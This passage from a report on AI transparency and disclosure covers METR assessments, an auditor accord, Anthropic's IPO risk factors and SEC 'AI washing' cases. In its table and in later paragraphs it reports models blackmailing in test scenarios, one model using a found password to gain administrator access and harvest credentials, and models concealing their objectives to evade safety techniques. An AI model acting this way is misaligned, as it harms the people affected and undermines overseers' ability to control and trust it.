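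METR openly says that its need for good relations with companies affected the result. It didn't challenge many redactions, and it mentioned them only where it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions. It tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim because it was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. This rule is reasonable, but readers can't check how METR applied it. METR is funded by donations, although companies it has assessed have also given it model access and free use.

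OpenAI had broader powers over the Hugging Face investigation. It could redact any private information except an agreed description of the scope and terms, though METR and Redwood explained how important the redactions were. A company with that right could remove a finding because it was embarrassing, even if it never did so.

Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every three months. Companies could correct factual errors and redact sensitive material. They could not redact findings merely because they looked bad, a limit Amodei has also proposed. The assessor would have the final say over the text and would state whether any redaction affected the conclusions. The company would then publish which recommendations it accepted and report on its progress.

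The paper also discusses an exit clause that would let a company block the findings as long as the public learned the purpose and dates of the assessment. This might persuade a hesitant company to take part, but it would also let the company withhold the results that matter most, and the paper ultimately recommends guarantees against such a veto. Strict terms could mean that fewer companies volunteer, which is the best argument for making assessment compulsory, as Illinois has begun to do.

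### The White House accord

Several companies may have outside auditors before the Illinois requirement begins. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September, which the law firm Arnold & Porter describes as a set of voluntary commitments.

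The accord mainly brings audits sooner, since the Illinois audits don't start until 2028. But minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so some auditors may be hired before anyone has settled what they should check. A company that missed the deadline would break a public promise to the president but would face no legal penalty under the accord. If the auditors report only to the companies that pay them, customers will have no new reports to read.

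## What companies tell investors

A company that sells shares to the public in the United States has to describe its main risks to every buyer, whereas an auditor hired under the White House accord may report only to the company that pays it. Anthropic published the registration statement for its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, on 26 October 2026. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that risk factors take up 93 of the statement's 335 pages. Many of the admissions are blunter than anything in a launch post, but few of those about safety include a number.

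### What the law requires

A product page mainly has to avoid deceiving customers, but a registration statement must also set out the material factors that make the shares risky. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the statement contains a material falsehood, or if it omits a material fact that the rules required or that readers needed to avoid being misled. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

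Companies have a stronger duty to disclose in a registration statement than under consumer law or the general rule against securities fraud. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that a company can break that general rule by telling a half-truth, but not by staying completely silent. A company can be sued for leaving required information out of a registration statement.

Companies also take a legal risk if they describe something as a possibility when it has already happened. In 2023 a federal appeals court let investors sue Facebook partly because it had warned that someone could misuse its users' data when the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already done so. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". Cases like Facebook's probably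 explain this wording, though "may be circumvented" would probably have been enough on a product page.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share sales, reviews a company's draft registration statement before the company can sell shares. Anthropic (2026) submitted its draft confidentially on 1 June, almost five months before the public version appeared. No outside body routinely reviews system cards in this way. But the SEC doesn't guarantee that the final document is accurate, and the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

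### The filing and the technical reports

Readers can compare the filing with Anthropic's system cards and other technical reports in their coverage of blackmail, unauthorised access to other organisations' computers, and help for people who want to build weapons.

| Subject | Registration statement | Technical reports | More specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | The most capable models could give "meaningful assistance" to someone developing chemical or biological weapons | In a 2025 trial, people using Claude Opus 4 wrote plans for acquiring biological weapons that scored about 2.5 times as high as those of people with only the internet | Technical reports |
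| Blackmail | AI models, including Anthropic's, have shown behaviour "resembling blackmail" | Claude Opus 4 did this in 84% of runs of one test and 96% of another | Technical reports |
| Unauthorised access | Four models got into real systems during tests, with an account of what one of them did | Four incidents, with the number of transcripts Anthropic searched | About equal |

Customers learn less from Anthropic's web page on its voluntary commitments than investors learn from the filing. The page lists techniques that Anthropic "may employ", such as regular evaluations and attempts by staff and outsiders to make its models misbehave, but it doesn't include what Anthropic has found. In the filing, Anthropic concedes that the safeguards are incomplete and that people have got round them.

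The passage on unauthorised access is the most informative of the three because it describes an event that an investor can picture, and the investor can then ask whether it could happen again at a customer's office. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports Anthropic's account of how one model found a password and used it to gain administrator access. The model then collected more credentials, changed system settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic added that it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own or trying to evade oversight.

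The blackmail passage is much vaguer, which may make Anthropic look worse than its test results do. The blackmail tests used artificial scenarios. TechSpot's *Anthropic warns IPO investors its AI could end humanity* reports that Anthropic has said its newer models, starting with Claude Haiku 4.5, no longer resort to blackmail in those scenarios. An investor who read only the words "resembling blackmail" would not know how often it happened, under what conditions, or that the company thought it had largely fixed the problem.

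A marketing department would have included that context, but a lawyer has less reason to, because a company is more likely to be sued for warning too little than for warning too much. A securities filing can therefore give too much weight to risks, while a launch post can give them too little.

Anthropic also admitted things about its own operations that customers would rarely see on a product page. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning that misaligned models could undermine the code and safety research they now help produce. Anthropic wrote that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result". It said only that models write a "large and growing" share of its code.

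### Long lists of harms without likelihoods

Critics of risk factors argue that liability gives companies a reason to list every conceivable harm but no reason to estimate how likely each one is. Suppose two companies list the same 50 possible accidents. If each accident has a 0.1% chance of happening in a given year at the first company and a 10% chance at the second, the first can expect one accident every 20 years and the second can expect five a year. Both could publish identical risk sections without omitting any of these accidents.

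The length of Anthropic's filing gives this objection some support. The risk section runs to 69,800 words, by the count in Mills's article, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing. It would take about four and a half hours to read at a pace that covers an average system card in two. But Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, disclosed 50,400 words of risk factors, so a long list need not mean an unusually dangerous product. Jay Ritter, a professor who studies IPOs, notes in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks.

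The passages quoted above vary in how informative they are. The account of the break-ins is clearly informative because it describes a particular event. The sentence about circumvented safeguards is more useful than one saying only that this "may" happen, but it would be equally true if people had got round them twice or two million times. The passage on existential risk is the weakest. ABC News quotes Anthropic as writing that "concerns have been raised", inside and outside the company, that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This reports other people's worries without committing Anthropic to any view of the danger.

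Nolan notes that Dario Amodei has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. Investors who know that figure will read the passage very differently from those who don't. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk briefly and in the passive voice, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary business problem, and plays down the danger "quite a lot". Mills calls the filing unusually candid. Both are right given what they are comparing it with. Mills compares it with other companies' filings, and Mowshowitz compares it with what Anthropic's leaders and staff say elsewhere.

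Anthropic had reasons to avoid both blunt and mild wording. The State of AI, a website about the industry, argues that describing the risk as bluntly as Anthropic's own staff do would give plaintiffs' lawyers and hostile senators a document to quote. If the wording were mild, a senior alignment researcher would be publicly contradicting the filing. Reporting the concerns of unnamed people avoids some of both problems. Anthropic also told investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation", which is unusually direct evidence that the people who write such documents consider legal exposure.

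The law also makes it risky to give a probability. US securities law protects companies from many lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong, if they add suitable warnings, but this protection doesn't cover IPOs. Nobody has a reliable method for estimating the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened, either. These are good reasons to leave out forecasts, but they don't explain why a company would leave out results it has already published, such as the 84% and 96% blackmail rates.

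Anthropic was far more precise about money. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, describes the amendment of 2 November, which brought the accounts up to September. Anthropic reported an operating loss of $567 million for the quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the previous one. It attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing bought at short notice, at much higher prices than under its long contracts, and to $2.0 billion in charges for matching donations. Accounting rules require companies to report such figures, even when they are unfavourable, and define how to calculate them, but no equivalent rule requires a company to report how often its model deceives a user.

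The safety statement that came closest to being measurable was in the same amendment, where Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" its own policy's definition of dramatically faster progress caused by AI. This is much better than a general warning that AI might speed up research, because it refers to a threshold in a published policy and roughly indicates when Anthropic might reach it. However, Anthropic itself still decides whether it has crossed the threshold.

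### Risks to investors and risks to everyone else

A harm belongs in a filing's risk factors if it could cost shareholders money. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that this standard leaves out many of the people AI affects. Chakravorti, a business dean at Tufts University, keeps a register of 103 AI risks with the charity Oxfam and used it to look for gaps in the filing. The filing mentions overreliance on AI once, in passing, and never mentions deskilling, the loss of abilities people no longer practise. The register includes the case of a Polish doctor who became less skilled after relying on an algorithm.

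Counting words is a crude test. Chakravorti acknowledges that Anthropic did warn that human oversight can fail under pressure to be more productive, which is part of the same subject. Chakravorti also created the register used to judge the filing. Still, Chakravorti's basic point is correct. If a translation model dropped "not" from a hospital's dosage instructions, the developer's shareholders would need to hear about it only if the lawsuits or lost sales were large enough to matter to a company with quarterly revenue of $17 billion. The frontier AI laws have a similar gap.

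Chakravorti proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", that would cover harms to people outside the company and explain who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must balance profit against a stated public purpose, and Delaware law already requires it to report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects. Chakravorti complains that Anthropic's disclosures so far describe effort rather than results. A Public Risk Statement could easily have the same flaw unless someone specified which results it had to include.

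The warnings did not visibly deter investors. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, gave an expected price of $70 to $78 a share. Two days later the shares went on sale at $83, according to the Associated Press. This is only weak evidence that companies can disclose risks without deterring investors, because most of the warnings were already public and buyers may have skipped them as boilerplate. The risks may even have helped the sale. Ortutay writes that AI's enormous risk, combined with its potential, is in some ways Anthropic's main selling point, since the company courts businesses by emphasising safety.

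### AI risks in other companies' annual reports

Publicly traded companies must describe their material risks every year. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) examined more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 US-listed companies. The share that mentioned a risk from AI rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024. Legal and competitive risks came up most often, though companies increasingly mentioned cyberattacks, fraud and the technical limits of AI systems.

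The study found that many of the statements were generic or gave little detail about what the company was doing to reduce the risk. Most of the companies use AI rather than build it, and a bank, for example, may not know how often its supplier's chatbot is wrong. The figures therefore show how quickly AI warnings became standard, but very little about how candid developers are.

### SEC cases over exaggerated AI claims

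The SEC has acted against several companies and executives for "AI washing", which means exaggerating what a company's AI does.

| Company | What investors or clients heard | What the SEC found or alleged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, an investment adviser | It used machine learning on clients' own data, such as their spending, to choose investments | It did not have that capability | $225,000 penalty, March 2024 |
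| Global Predictions, an investment adviser | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | The claim was false | $175,000 penalty, March 2024 |
| Presto Automation, a restaurant technology company | Its voice system removed the need for staff to take drive-through orders | Most orders needed human help | Order to stop, with no fine, January 2025 |
| Nate, a shopping app | AI completed purchases automatically | Contractors completed them by hand | Civil and criminal charges against the founder, Albert Saniger, April 2025 |

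Delphia and Global Predictions settled without admitting or denying the findings. The case against Saniger involves far more money. Prosecutors said investors had put in more than $40 million and that the app's true automation rate was effectively zero.

As in the Workado settlement, regulators in these cases started from a specific claim and compared it with the facts. They did not act against any of the four companies for describing a working product accurately but leaving out its error rate. Presto's case comes closest, because the share of orders that needed a person is the kind of limitation a good system card would include. If Presto had told investors that figure from the start, the SEC would have had much less to object to, even with the same system.
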